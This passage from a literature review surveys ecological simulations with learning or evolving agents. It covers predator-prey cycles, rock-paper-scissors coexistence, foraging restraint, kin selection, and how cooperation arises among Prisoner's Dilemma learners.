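The learning in this study was also limited. Only the predators learned, while the prey moved at random. The thousands of predators shared a single neural network, which learned from all their experience, so the population was closer to one learner than to thousands of independent ones. A newborn could therefore hunt as well as an adult. Predators could still differ somewhat in behaviour, because each had its own view of the world and its own identity code.

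Later work shows that population cycles can appear without any learning. In *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026) simulated sheep and wolves controlled by neural networks with fixed random weights. They searched for values of twelve ecological parameters, such as how much energy a wolf takes from a sheep and how long an animal must stay well fed before it breeds. The search favoured settings in which wolf numbers followed sheep numbers after a delay, both species survived, and neither reached the program's limit of 400 animals.

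The search over ecological parameters produced sustained cycles even though the animals had random networks and had learned nothing. Mandl and colleagues repeated the search with networks that they had first evolved to gain energy, and again found cycles. The cycles were smoother with random networks, but the animals' numbers came close to the limit, and the researchers had to cover the whole arena with grass to keep the sheep fed. Neither kind of network produced sustained cycles when the ecological parameters were chosen at random.

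Populations can cycle without learning, and skilled animals don't always produce cycles. But Mandl and colleagues selected for cycles, so their results don't show how often untrained populations would cycle without that selection.

### When both predators and prey learn

Learning can make population cycles more regular. In *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2020), Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas trained predators and prey on a grid of 600 by 600 squares. When the animals moved at random, their numbers rose and fell irregularly, and prey often stayed close to zero for a long time. Populations of trained animals rose and fell in regular cycles with much lower peaks, about 1,200 predators and 800 prey.

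Animals with a different set of trained weights behaved differently in the same world. Their numbers cycled for the first 10,000 steps and then held steady. Yamada and colleagues couldn't say which set was better, because this kind of training rarely finds the best policy. A single trained population is therefore weak evidence about how learning affects ecosystems in general.

In another version, animals had to be near a mate to breed. Predators that moved at random rarely met mates once they became scarce, and prey numbers kept increasing. Populations of trained animals rose and fell in cycles that gradually became smaller. Yamada and colleagues identify these as quasi-cycles, in which chance births and deaths keep disturbing populations that would otherwise stabilize.

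They also used the mating version to compare three types of animal. One moved at random, one used a trained policy that no longer changed, and one started with the same policy but kept learning. The random animals of both species soon died out. The prey that kept learning eventually replaced those that had stopped. The two trained types of predator remained about equally common, so further learning gave them no clear advantage.

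We can't tell from Yamada and colleagues' simulations whether learning prevents extinction, because their program kept adding animals. In the mating version, it added one predator and one prey animal at every step to stop either population from reaching zero. The version without mating also guaranteed new animals.

The 2019 study by Wang and colleagues did allow extinction. Its simulation started with 500 predators and 2,000 prey on a grid of 100 by 100 squares and ran for 20,000 steps. The table shows the average population sizes, depending on which species learned and when they learned.

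| Which species learned | Average predators | Average prey | Did predators survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 881 | 1,655 | Yes |
| Predators only | 934 | 1,849 | Yes |
| Prey only | 813 | 1,760 | Yes |
| Both | 730 | 1,732 | Yes |
| Both, with prey starting 500 steps later | 825 | 1,944 | Yes |
| Both, with predators starting 500 steps later | 565 | 3,617 | No |
| Both, with predators training twice as often | 532 | 3,790 | No |
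| Both, with prey training twice as often | 819 | 1,922 | Yes |

There were more of both species when only the predators learned than when neither did. When only the prey learned, prey numbers rose less and predator numbers fell. The average number of prey was highest in the two runs where predators died out, partly because nothing ate the prey after that.

Learning predators may have left more prey alive partly because of how they were rewarded. At each step, a predator gained 20 points for every prey animal next to it, 10 for each one two squares away and 1 for each one farther away but still in view. If it saw none, it lost 10 points. It could therefore earn a high reward by staying near many prey as well as by eating them.

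Wang and colleagues suggest that the predators that started late died out because they fell behind the prey, and that those that trained more often died out because they settled early on a strategy that the prey then learned to defeat. Each extinction happened in a single run, so chance could also explain it. But the prey were learning in both runs, which fits the researchers' view that learning prey can endanger predators. In a follow-up, *A reinforcement learning-based predator-prey model*, Wang, Zheng and Wang (2020) again found that learning by predators made the ecosystem more stable.

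Park and colleagues found a clearer benefit when both species learned. They placed 100 predators and 500 prey on a 50-by-50 grid. Predators received 1 point for a catch, and prey lost 1 point when caught. When the animals moved at random, both populations were small and fluctuated widely, which put them at risk of dying out. Populations of trained animals were larger and fluctuated less.

In three simulations, the animals moved at random for 500 steps and then switched to their trained policies. Each time, both populations grew and became steadier. The policies also worked when the researchers changed the starting numbers by 20% or used a grid of 40 by 40 or 60 by 60 squares. Because the animals had finished learning before the tests, these results are further evidence that a population can keep cycling without continuing to learn.

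The training method may explain why learning together raised both populations in Park's study but lowered them in Wang's. Park and colleagues repeatedly trained each species against a fixed version of the other before updating both. In Wang's study, both networks changed throughout training. When Park and colleagues tested, in their own world, a form of Q-learning similar to Wang's, the populations were less stable.

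The rules about movement also differed. In Park's world, prey that stepped onto a predator's square were eaten, so prey moving at random often walked into predators. They could survive much better by learning to avoid this mistake. In Wang's world, an attempt to step onto an occupied square failed, so prey had less to gain from learning.

Lopez Ruiz (2026), in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, trained predators and prey alternately and tested them in 2,000-step simulations with 50 random seeds. Policies that produced ecologically realistic hunting, with kills spread among the predators, consistently failed to keep both species alive.

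### Three species that chase one another

In *Decoding species coexistence*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a model with three species, each both predator and prey. As in rock-paper-scissors, species A eats B, B eats C, and C eats A. Animals on a 100 by 100 grid could eat a neighbour, reproduce into an empty site or swap places with a neighbour.

In the original version of the model, all animals move at the same fixed rate. If they move slowly, the species form spiral waves that chase one another across the grid, and all three survive. Faster movement makes the waves larger. Once the waves are almost as large as the grid, one species is likely to disappear. Its prey then has no predator and eats the third species. Above a certain speed, at least one species is almost certain to disappear.

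Jiang and colleagues let animals adjust their movement to the number of predators and prey among their four neighbours. An animal could choose from seven movement rates, from about 1/400 to 400 times the normal rate. It received a reward of 2 for eating and 0.5 for surviving a round. All members of a species shared one table of Q-values, which the researchers compare to knowledge passed down by ancestors. During learning, the animals chose rates at random. The researchers then fixed the tables and let the animals act on them.

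Extinction now occurred in fewer than 10% of runs at every baseline speed tested, including speeds at which it had been almost certain. Animals learned to flee when predators were near and stay put when prey were near. This prevented spiral waves from forming, so all three species remained spread across the grid. They could coexist as long as the two behaviors were in balance, but too much of either put them at risk.

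Each result averaged 1,000 runs, so it is much more reliable than the single runs in Wang's study. But the benefit comes from the ability to adjust movement, which doesn't have to be learned. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier model in which species also coexisted at high speeds when animals followed a hand-written rule to leave unsuitable places and stay in suitable ones. Learning can find a similar rule from simple rewards, so a researcher doesn't have to write it.

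The animals were rewarded for their own meals and survival, not for the survival of other species, so coexistence was a side effect of each species' policy. Learning can also give one species an advantage over others. When Jiang and colleagues mixed learning species with species that moved at a fixed rate, the learning species did better. In *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance*, Yu and Jack (2025) let only one species learn, with the aim of increasing its own population, and their algorithm found the best strategies for doing so.

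### Testing how ecosystems respond to damage

Researchers now use learning agents to model particular habitats. *Predicting Ecosystem Resilience Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 preprint, describes simulations of ten alpine ecosystems with wolves, chamois (a goat-like mountain animal) and vegetation. The aim was to predict, without writing rules for how the animals behave, how well such ecosystems withstand habitat loss, hunting and heat stress.

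Strannegård, Palka and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based ecosystem modeling with deep reinforcement learning*, simulated the same kinds of animals and threats. They tested whether the model reproduced several patterns found in nature. Wolves and chamois coexisted for long periods in several landscapes, and their behaviour broadly resembled that of the real species. The model also performed better than one with hand-written rules.

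Reproducing these patterns makes the model more credible, but doesn't show that its predictions about damage are correct. Mandl and colleagues' sheep and wolves had realistic population cycles even when they moved aimlessly. A model can therefore produce the right cycles and still be wrong about what the animals would do in a heatwave. A stronger test would be to compare its predictions with records from a place where hunting or temperatures had changed.

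*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem* (Palak, 2026), a master's thesis that Strannegård supervised, gives more detail on how agents cope with unfamiliar land. Palak simulated wolves and sheep that needed water as well as food. Sheep had to move between lakes and three kinds of grass, which regrew at different speeds. Young and old animals moved more slowly and were easier to catch. One neural network controlled both species, and animals received a reward of 1 for every step they survived.

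Palak measured how long both species stayed alive, up to a limit of 4,000 steps. Both survived to the limit in 8 of 10 runs with agents trained with PPO, and in 2 of 10 with agents that followed hand-written rules. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Palak corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence that learned behaviour was better is therefore suggestive, and it also depends on how good the hand-written rules were.

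Training was faster when animals that died reappeared immediately somewhere else. With this change, performance levelled off after about 2 million training steps, whereas under the normal rules it was still changing after 4 million. This kept population sizes constant during training, so the animals learned to feed, drink and escape without experiencing population growth or decline. They could still coexist when Palak tested them in a world where deaths were permanent.

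Palak made ten maps from satellite images of Stelvio National Park in Italy to test the agents on more realistic terrain. The agents had trained only on computer-generated maps, but they did not do significantly worse on any of the new ones. On the first three, both species survived to the limit in 10, 9 and 10 out of 10 runs.

But the test could have missed a real drop in performance on some maps. With ten runs per map and a correction for ten comparisons, a map would have counted as significantly worse only if every run on it had failed. The maps also used only the colours in the images, with green areas becoming grass and dark blue areas becoming water. They left out altitude, so a steep slope was as easy to cross as a meadow.

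## Populations that evolve without a set reward

In most ecosystems where learning agents are born and die, the designer still chooses a reward, such as a point for each catch or each step survived. Some researchers set no reward. Their agents must eat to stay alive and can reproduce when they have enough energy. Each offspring receives a copy of its parent's neural network with small random changes, a method called neuroevolution. Any restraint or aggression must come from selection alone, as swarming did in Olson and colleagues' prey.

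Polyworld (1994) was an early world of this kind. Its agents got energy by eating food or by killing and eating one another, and they reproduced when two agents in the same place both chose to mate (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2011, *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*).

### From birth to reproduction

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), an agent starts next to its parent with 65 units of energy. Each step uses 0.1 units, and any action other than staying idle uses 1 more. If the agent moves at every step and finds no food, it dies after 60 steps.

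An agent starts with 65 units of energy and gains 20 from each plant it eats. It can't reproduce in its first 100 steps, and after that it needs at least 85 units. If it is active at every step, it uses 110 units in those 100 steps, so it has to eat seven plants to qualify (65 + 140 − 110 = 95). Reproducing uses 30 units and leaves it with about as much energy as it had at birth. The offspring appears beside it with a copy of its network, changed by adding a small random number to each weight.

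The agent learns nothing during its life. If its network does not respond to plants, the agent starves and leaves no offspring. The designer still influences which behaviours spread by setting how much energy each action uses and how much an agent needs to reproduce.

### Greedy and restrained foragers

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) adapted the 2017 orchard to this design. The simulated world had 400 by 200 cells and ran for a million steps without a reset, so each generation inherited whatever food the last one had left. The paper describes thousands of agents, although its settings cap the population at 1,000.

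Plants spread to neighbouring cells, faster in some regions than in others. They also appear on each empty cell with a probability of 0.00005 per step, which on a bare map would add about four plants per step. One plant supports an agent for 40 steps, so four plants per step could feed about 160 agents. Overharvesting can therefore shrink the population without starving every agent.

Three of the five runs still collapsed after several generations. In one of the surviving runs, food was plentiful at first and most agents travelled widely. Food then became scarcer, and after about 200,000 steps some agents hardly moved and stayed near patches of plants, waiting for the plants to spread. Both types lasted until the end. In a second run, agents stripped almost all the patches, and most of the population travelled. Agents that stayed in one place were common only for short periods, perhaps when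 a patch had survived long enough to be worth waiting beside.

The researchers then tested 50 agents from the end of a run, each alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. They counted the 20-step periods in which an agent could see food, and measured its greediness as the share of those in which it ate. Nine of the 50 were less greedy when food was plentiful. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone would produce a difference in only two or three agents. Plants didn't regrow in this test, so the agents gained nothing by waiting. The nine were probably following a habit that had helped them in the large world.

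When the researchers let the test agents reproduce, average consumption rose, then later slowed again as the agents spread out and stayed near food without eating it. Restraint in this world therefore depended on which other agents were present, and most of the agents tested didn't show it.

### Attacking and eating the dead

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) ran populations of more than 60,000 agents on square grids from 64 to 1,024 cells a side. Each agent had its own network, whereas the millions of predators in the 2017 learning study shared one.

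These agents need water, energy and biomass, which their bodies are made of. The total biomass never changes, and energy grows on any free biomass. When an agent dies, everything it carried drops where it stood, and other agents can eat it. An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker.

The first networks are random, so the first attacks are accidental. An attacker that eats its victim's remains may gain enough biomass to reproduce, and its offspring inherit the tendency to attack. The designers made it possible for agents to attack each other and eat the dead, but selection determined how often agents attacked.

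The researchers compared agents that could see the surrounding seven-by-seven square with "blind" agents, which could sense only their direction and the resources in their own cell. The table shows averages over four runs in a world covered by water.

| Cells per side | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Time spent attacking, sighted | Time spent attacking, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
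|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 1.1% | 14.8% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

On the largest grid, sighted agents attacked less than a quarter as often as blind ones, but each attack was three times as deadly. Multiplying the two rates shows that sighted agents killed less often overall, with roughly 11 kills per 1,000 agent-steps compared with 16 for blind agents. Sighted agents also moved less and ate more, which helps explain their larger populations.

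The pattern is less clear on small grids. Blind agents sometimes gathered in clusters, where one attack could kill several of them. The 14.8% figure comes mostly from a single run in which the population died out. In the other three runs on that grid, blind agents attacked about 1% of the time.

A behaviour can also become common by chance. Yaeger and colleagues tested for this in Polyworld by repeating each run with births and deaths at the same times, but choosing at random which agents reproduced and which died. The complexity of the agents' neural activity at first rose faster under natural selection, but later became higher in the random populations.

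Bejjani and colleagues found different evidence that selection affected attacks. When they halved the damage an attack did, agents attacked less often and the population grew. Random drift alone is unlikely to produce that response. But they counted only attacks and kills, so their results don't show how much of the population's food came from dead agents.

### Why larger worlds last longer

Bejjani and colleagues studied survival in a world with water on one side and a beach on the other. Agents without a compass often wandered inland, couldn't find their way back and died of thirst. Their biomass stayed on land, which left less in the water to form new bodies, and the population shrank. Agents with a compass could evolve to walk inland, eat the biomass of the dead and return to the water, which the researchers call mining.

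Populations with a compass survived all four runs on each of the three largest grids, but died out in one of four runs on the 128 grid and three of four on the 64 grid. Populations without a compass survived all four runs on the 1,024 grid and died out in every run on every other grid.

Because there were only four runs per grid, the researchers also compared 192 runs on the 128 and 512 grids, 135 of which ended in extinction. Their analysis included the runs that outlasted the experiment. At any given time, a surviving population was about 25 times as likely to die out on the smaller grid as on the larger one. Mining appeared about six times as fast on the larger grid.

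The size of the starting population made little difference. On a 256 grid, runs that began with 128 or 8,192 agents soon reached similar numbers, and mining was about equally common in both. The number of agents the world could support mattered more, because a larger population is less likely to die out by chance and produces more mutations.

The researchers also checked whether one large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared four worlds of 512 cells a side with 64 worlds of 128 cells a side, keeping the total area and number of starting agents the same. Mining appeared in all the large worlds, but many of the small populations died out.

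This result rules out simple averaging, but agents in large worlds may still evolve in the same way as agents in small ones. A 512 × 512 grid has the area of 16 grids of 128 × 128. If each small grid had a 50% chance of producing mining (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99.99%. In a connected world, the successful agents could then spread to the other areas.

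Larger worlds also gave more consistent results in some comparisons. Average population differed between sighted runs by about 2% on the 512 grid and 8% on the 128 grid. But on the 1,024 grid, one sighted run averaged 58,354 agents while the others averaged about 65,000. Blind populations varied about as much on the 512 grid as on the 128 grid. The evidence that larger worlds prevent extinction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make every outcome more predictable.

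### Programs that evolve how they copy themselves

In these worlds, the designer writes the reproduction rule. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) lets that rule evolve too. It starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. Programs meet in pairs and share one memory, and a program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. None of them can do this at first, but programs that copy themselves appear over time.

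Each program receives 24 units of energy per meeting and uses 1 for each instruction it runs. The more energy it has relative to its partner, the more likely it is to run the next instruction. One instruction steals energy from the partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy is lost.

Suppose copying uses 11 units and a theft takes 16 from the victim. If neither program steals, each gains 24 − 11 = 13. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and its victim loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the programs do not remember past partners. With random pairing, the replicator equation predicts that thieves will take over.

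Stealing nevertheless stayed rare. Thieves also remained a minority when the researchers turned off mutation and added a few copiers and a few stealing instructions to a random population. When they varied how much energy each theft wasted, thieves averaged between 17% and 21% of the population whether a theft lost 75% of the energy or 5%, so waste alone doesn't explain why stealing was limited.

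Jha and colleagues' explanation depends on when copying happens. They tested it in a simpler model in which each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Agents with more energy have a better chance of controlling the copying. Two cooperators gain 2 each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. Changing only the order of events reversed the result.

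1. If agents interact before their energy determines who copies, defectors take over. A defector can use what it has just gained to win control.
2. If their energy determines who copies before they interact, cooperators take over, even when the copying itself comes afterwards. A defector's gain comes too late to affect that copy.
3. If one agent copies itself before they interact, cooperators also take over. Both partners now have the same strategy, so cooperators gain 2 each and defectors lose 0.5 each.

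When the order could evolve along with the strategy, cooperation took over as long as mutual defection didn't increase the agents' energy. When mutual defection gave each agent 1 unit of energy, cooperators remained a substantial share of the population but didn't take over.

Cooperation can therefore last without memory or fixed neighbours if a defector can't immediately turn its gains into offspring. In the third case, cooperation also benefits from a form of relatedness, because an agent that has just copied itself interacts with its copy.

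"Cooperation" here means only not stealing, and a program that never steals still erases its partner's code when it reproduces. Stealing also became common in a variant where the richer program always ran first and programs with large reserves stopped receiving free energy. When some locations received more energy than others, randomly paired populations ended up with simple programs and little energy, while populations whose members met only their neighbours kept more energy and evolved more complex programs.

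### Whether restraint helps relatives

Offspring start in their parent's cell in Hamon and colleagues' world and directly behind their parent in Bejjani and colleagues' world, so neighbours are often relatives. An agent that leaves food nearby may be feeding others whose networks are almost the same as its own. In Nowak's account, relatedness can sustain cooperation in this way.

However, the agent may also return and eat the food itself, so restraint could spread without any benefit to relatives. Hamon and colleagues left the role of kinship for future work. In their test with reproduction, the new competitors were the agents' own offspring, yet average consumption rose. The presence of relatives therefore didn't make agents more restrained immediately.

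Pepper and Smuts (2000) propose another explanation in *A mechanism for the Evolution of Altruism Among Non-kin*. Foragers tend to leave places with little food, so restrained foragers stay together where their own restraint has kept food plentiful. Similar agents can then become neighbours without being related. In Le Page and Bommel's version of the model, however, newborns take the free place nearest their parent, so relatives still live close together.

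Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested kinship more directly by letting agents give a plant's worth of energy to an adjacent agent. They made survival harder for the young, for example by making each plant less nourishing to them. Agents gave more food, and gave a larger share of it to their own offspring, when feeding did more to extend a young agent's life. This held even after the researchers accounted for how often agents faced their offspring.

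They then made two separate changes. When agents couldn't recognise their offspring, this pattern weakened. When newborns were placed at random locations, it weakened considerably more. Local birth was therefore important, but the test doesn't separate the effects of kinship and space, because random placement can put offspring too far away for a parent to feed and also changes how crowded each area is. The experiment concerns giving food away, and leaving food uneaten may evolve differently.

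*Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015) models consumers that have no neural networks and inherit only a birth rate and a death rate. A consumer that dies early leaves food for others, so a short life is a form of restraint. Shorter lives evolved in almost every version of the model where food was limited and offspring were born near their parents. Longer-lived mutants could do better for hundreds of generations before their descendants ran short of food, so a brief test of whether they could invade the population would have wrongly favoured them.

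In one version of the model, each consumer had two parents. Shorter lives still evolved when the second parent came from a nearby area, but not when it came from anywhere in the population. Choosing distant parents makes neighbours less closely related without spreading out the food. The result suggests that space alone isn't enough for shorter lives to evolve, although it comes from one setting of a very simple model.

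Werfel and colleagues also varied how far from its parent an offspring could appear. The table shows whether the population survived.

| Maximum distance in cells | Died out on a grid of | Survived on a grid of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
| 2 | 200 × 200 | 250 × 250 |
| 3 | 250 × 250 | 750 × 750 |

When offspring spread too far for the size of the grid, consumers that reproduced quickly and lived long took over and exhausted the food. A larger world can therefore help restrained consumers persist, as well as reduce the risk of extinction by chance.

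Other researchers have removed neighbourhoods altogether. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots rarely helped randomly chosen partners in any of ten runs, while robots paired with clones evolved to help often. This design separates the effect of relatedness from that of space, but because the robots lived in assigned pairs, the experiment doesn't show whether relatedness explains restraint around a shared food supply.

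Agents might also recognise relatives and help them selectively. Turchin and Burtsev (2006), in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, found that agents with evolved networks could attack and defend cooperatively when they could see inherited markers on one another. Bejjani and colleagues' agents also inherit a visible colour, so sighted agents could in principle treat relatives differently.

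None of these studies separates the effects of kinship and space on foraging restraint among neural-network agents without rewards. An experiment could do this by placing each newborn beside a randomly chosen adult instead of its parent. Agents would still be born in clusters, but their neighbours would no longer be relatives. If restraint disappeared, kinship had probably caused it, and if restraint remained, agents were probably benefiting from the food they had left for themselves.

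## Experiments that mix cooperators, defectors and unlike learners

A population with both cooperators and defectors may stay mixed, end up with only one type, or collapse. The outcome depends partly on whether and how its members can change type. Some agents keep one type for life, so a type's share changes only through births and deaths. Others can switch type by copying a neighbour or by learning. Agents may also learn at different speeds.

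If agents keep one type for life, a mixture lasts when each type earns more than the other while it is rare. Suppose agents meet at random and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and let x be the share of cooperators. In Chicken, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, cooperators earn 1 + 2x and defectors earn 4x. Whichever type is in the minority earns more, so the population settles at half of each. In the Stag Hunt, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, cooperators earn 4x and defectors earn 1 + 2x, so whichever type starts with more than half takes over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always take over.

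### Cooperators, defectors and fighters

In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025) added fighters to a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They placed 10,000 agents on a grid, split equally among cooperators, defectors and fighters. In every round, each agent played its four neighbours and could then copy the type of one of them, usually if that neighbour had more resources. The agents did not learn from their own rewards.

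Two cooperators gained 1 each. A defector gained b from a cooperator, which got nothing, and two defectors got nothing. If either agent was a fighter, both staked some of their resources and the winner took the loser's stake. All agents lost 10% of their resources every round.

Fighters' survival depended on the share of resources each agent staked on fights. Fighters died out when that share was below about 40%. Above that, they coexisted with cooperators over a fairly wide range, and defectors disappeared. All three types coexisted only in a narrow band where the temptation b and the stakes were both fairly high. At b = 1.1, fighters peaked at just over 40% of the population when agents staked about 80% of their resources. Higher stakes reduced their numbers because losses grew along with winnings.

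Fighters also helped cooperators survive greater temptation to defect, up to b = 1.8 when agents staked 70%. This is probably because a defector can exploit only cooperators and has to risk its own resources when it is next to a fighter.

When the temptation was high enough, cooperators died out and the population entered what de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call a "dead economy". Defectors and fighters could both remain, but neither produced anything, so the population could stay mixed while its resources ran out. If it lost 10% per round, it would have 12% of its resources left after 20 rounds.

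Fighters also needed contests that a poorer agent had a reasonable chance of winning. An agent that stakes r₁ against r₂ wins with probability

r₁^γ / (r₁^γ + r₂^γ)

where γ sets how much the larger stake helps. The results above are for γ = 0.45, which gives an agent that stakes 1 against 4 a 35% chance of winning. At γ = 2, its chance would be only 6%. Cooperators were richer than fighters on average, and above a γ of about 0.6 fighters always died out.

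### Cooperators that learn where to go

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, instead kept every agent's type fixed and let agents learn only where to move. They placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. No agent was born or died. Cooperators gave up some of their payoff to produce a resource that both types consumed, and some of it spread to neighbouring patches. Agents earned less on crowded patches. They could see how rich and how crowded their own patch and the two next to it were, but not which agents were cooperators.

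The researchers measured clustering by dividing the variance in the number of cooperators per patch by the mean. Random placement gives a score of about 1. The table shows averages over ten training runs, measured after learning had stopped.

| Which agents learned | Clustering of cooperators | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.94 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 0.94 | 2,205 |
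| Cooperators only | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 7.9 | 1,977 |

Each patch held seven cooperators on average, so a score of 24.7 means a standard deviation of about 13. Many patches must have been nearly empty while a few were packed.

When only cooperators learned, those on poor patches moved towards a richer neighbouring patch 71% of the time and away from it 8% of the time. Each arrival added to production there, which attracted more cooperators. To test whether this preference caused the clusters, Zhang and Zhao gave all cooperators one simplified rule based on their average behaviour, and clustering stayed high, at 27.3. They then made cooperators equally likely to move towards or away from the richer patch, without changing how often they stayed put, and clustering fell to between 0.8 and 1.2.

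Clustering reduced the group's reward because it made patches more crowded without increasing production. Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they caused others raised the group's reward to 2,203 when both types learned and to 2,038 when only cooperators did.

Zhang and Zhao couldn't test whether clustering helps cooperators spread, because the number of cooperators never changed, but their figures give some indication. When only cooperators learned, their average reward fell slightly, from 3.38 to 3.23. The group's totals imply that the average for defectors, which still moved at random, fell from about 3.6 to 1.6. If reward had determined births, the cooperators' share would have grown. When defectors learned too, the totals imply that cooperators lived on patches hardly richer than under random movement, so they probably lost most of this advantage.

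The score of 7.9 also depends on how long the agents trained. With up to eight times as much training, clustering rose to about 20 when both types learned at the same rate.

### Agents that learn at different speeds

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models agents that all learn in the same way, though some change faster than others. They play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. An agent's strategy consists of p, its chance of cooperating after its partner has cooperated, and q, its chance of cooperating after its partner has defected.

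| Strategy | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 − c/b |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |

The difference r = p − q measures reciprocity, or how much an agent's behaviour depends on its partner's. If an agent cooperates in 10 more rounds out of every 100, it loses 10c. A partner with reciprocity r then cooperates in 10r more rounds, which gives the agent 10rb. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity is above c/b. If the benefit is twice the cost, this threshold is 0.5.

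This explains why generous tit-for-tat forgives a fraction 1 − c/b of defections. Its reciprocity is then c/b, so its partner earns the same whatever the partner does. If it forgave more often, its partner would gain by defecting.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with random starting strategies in a game where the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. At each step, every agent played all the others, then changed p and q in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest, with its learning rate setting the size of the change. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, they approached generous tit-for-tat and earned almost as much as if they had always cooperated.

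The population with varied rates went through four stages.

1. At the start, average reciprocity was about zero, so every agent gained by cooperating less. Fast learners soon defected nearly all the time, while slow learners had hardly changed.
2. Most partners now defected. Against them, forgiveness was costly, but an agent's response to cooperation hardly mattered because they so rarely cooperated. Slow learners therefore stopped forgiving but kept a high p.
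3. With forgiveness gone, some agents still nearly always returned cooperation. All agents occasionally cooperated by mistake, and between two of these agents a single mistake could start a long run of cooperation. If both have p = 0.95, one cooperative move leads to an average of 20, counting the first. If both have p = 0.5, it leads to only 2. These runs made a high p pay, and other agents raised theirs.
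4. When most agents had high reciprocity, forgiving also paid. Forgiveness rose until reciprocity fell back towards c/b, which is generous tit-for-tat.

To find out when the difference in learning speed mattered, the researchers switched the learning rates once forgiveness had disappeared. A population that started with varied rates still reached cooperation after the switch to equal, low rates, and one that started with equal rates still ended in defection after the switch to varied rates. The early stage therefore decided the outcome, because slow learners then preserved the strategies that cooperation would need later.

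Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the test with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. At all three sizes, cooperation was more common when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. More variation in learning rates let cooperation survive at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, though no amount of variation was enough at the lowest ones. Populations of 10 often had different outcomes under the same settings, because a population that small may by chance have no slow learner that starts with a high p. With 1,000 agents, almost every run at a given setting ended the same way, and a small change in the ratio could switch the result from defection to cooperation.

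### Recovering from a disturbance

Generous tit-for-tat's reciprocity is exactly at the threshold, c/b, so if every agent becomes slightly more forgiving, reciprocity drops below it and all of them gain by cooperating less. When agents have the same strategy and learning rate, they also change together, so no agent keeps a high p. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that such a population can never return to generous tit-for-tat, provided its learning rate isn't too high. If learning rates vary, slow learners again keep a high p while the others change, and cooperation can recover.

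The researchers also disturbed a random share of the agents in populations of 250 by moving each selected agent's strategy in a random direction. They ran 500 simulations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates. Every population with varied rates recovered, and none with equal rates did. The disturbances changed strategies by at most 0.01, so this doesn't show that cooperation would survive a large group of newly arrived defectors.

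Populations with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat, a cooperative strategy, when the researchers added a little random variation to each update. Random variation did not have this effect on isolated pairs. Of the 1,000 pairs tested with it, about 99% fell below 5% cooperation.

These agents can also calculate exactly which change would raise their payoff against the whole population, whereas an orchard agent has to estimate this from its own rewards.

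### Whether different kinds of learner can coexist

Wolfe and Plotkin's populations end up with nearly uniform behaviour but still contain both fast and slow learners, because each agent keeps its learning rate for life. If agents inherited their rates, selection might remove the slow learners.

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied sensitivity to payoffs, a related trait that agents do inherit. An agent compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned. A highly sensitive agent nearly always chooses the better action, while an insensitive one chooses almost at random. Agents that earn more have more offspring, which inherit their sensitivity with small mutations.

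In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the more sensitive of two agents defected more often and earned more, so sensitivity kept rising. In Chicken, a less sensitive agent could do better. Suppose an agent earns 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.1 for cooperating with a defector and nothing for mutual defection. If the less sensitive agent is cooperating with a defector, it has little to lose and often switches to defection. Both then earn nothing, and the more sensitive agent usually switches to cooperation. The less sensitive agent now earns 1.5 and has more to lose, so it is less likely to switch again.

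In many versions of Chicken, sensitivity therefore stopped rising at a moderate level. In some versions of the Stag Hunt, the population split into groups with different sensitivities, which coexisted even though selection could have removed either.

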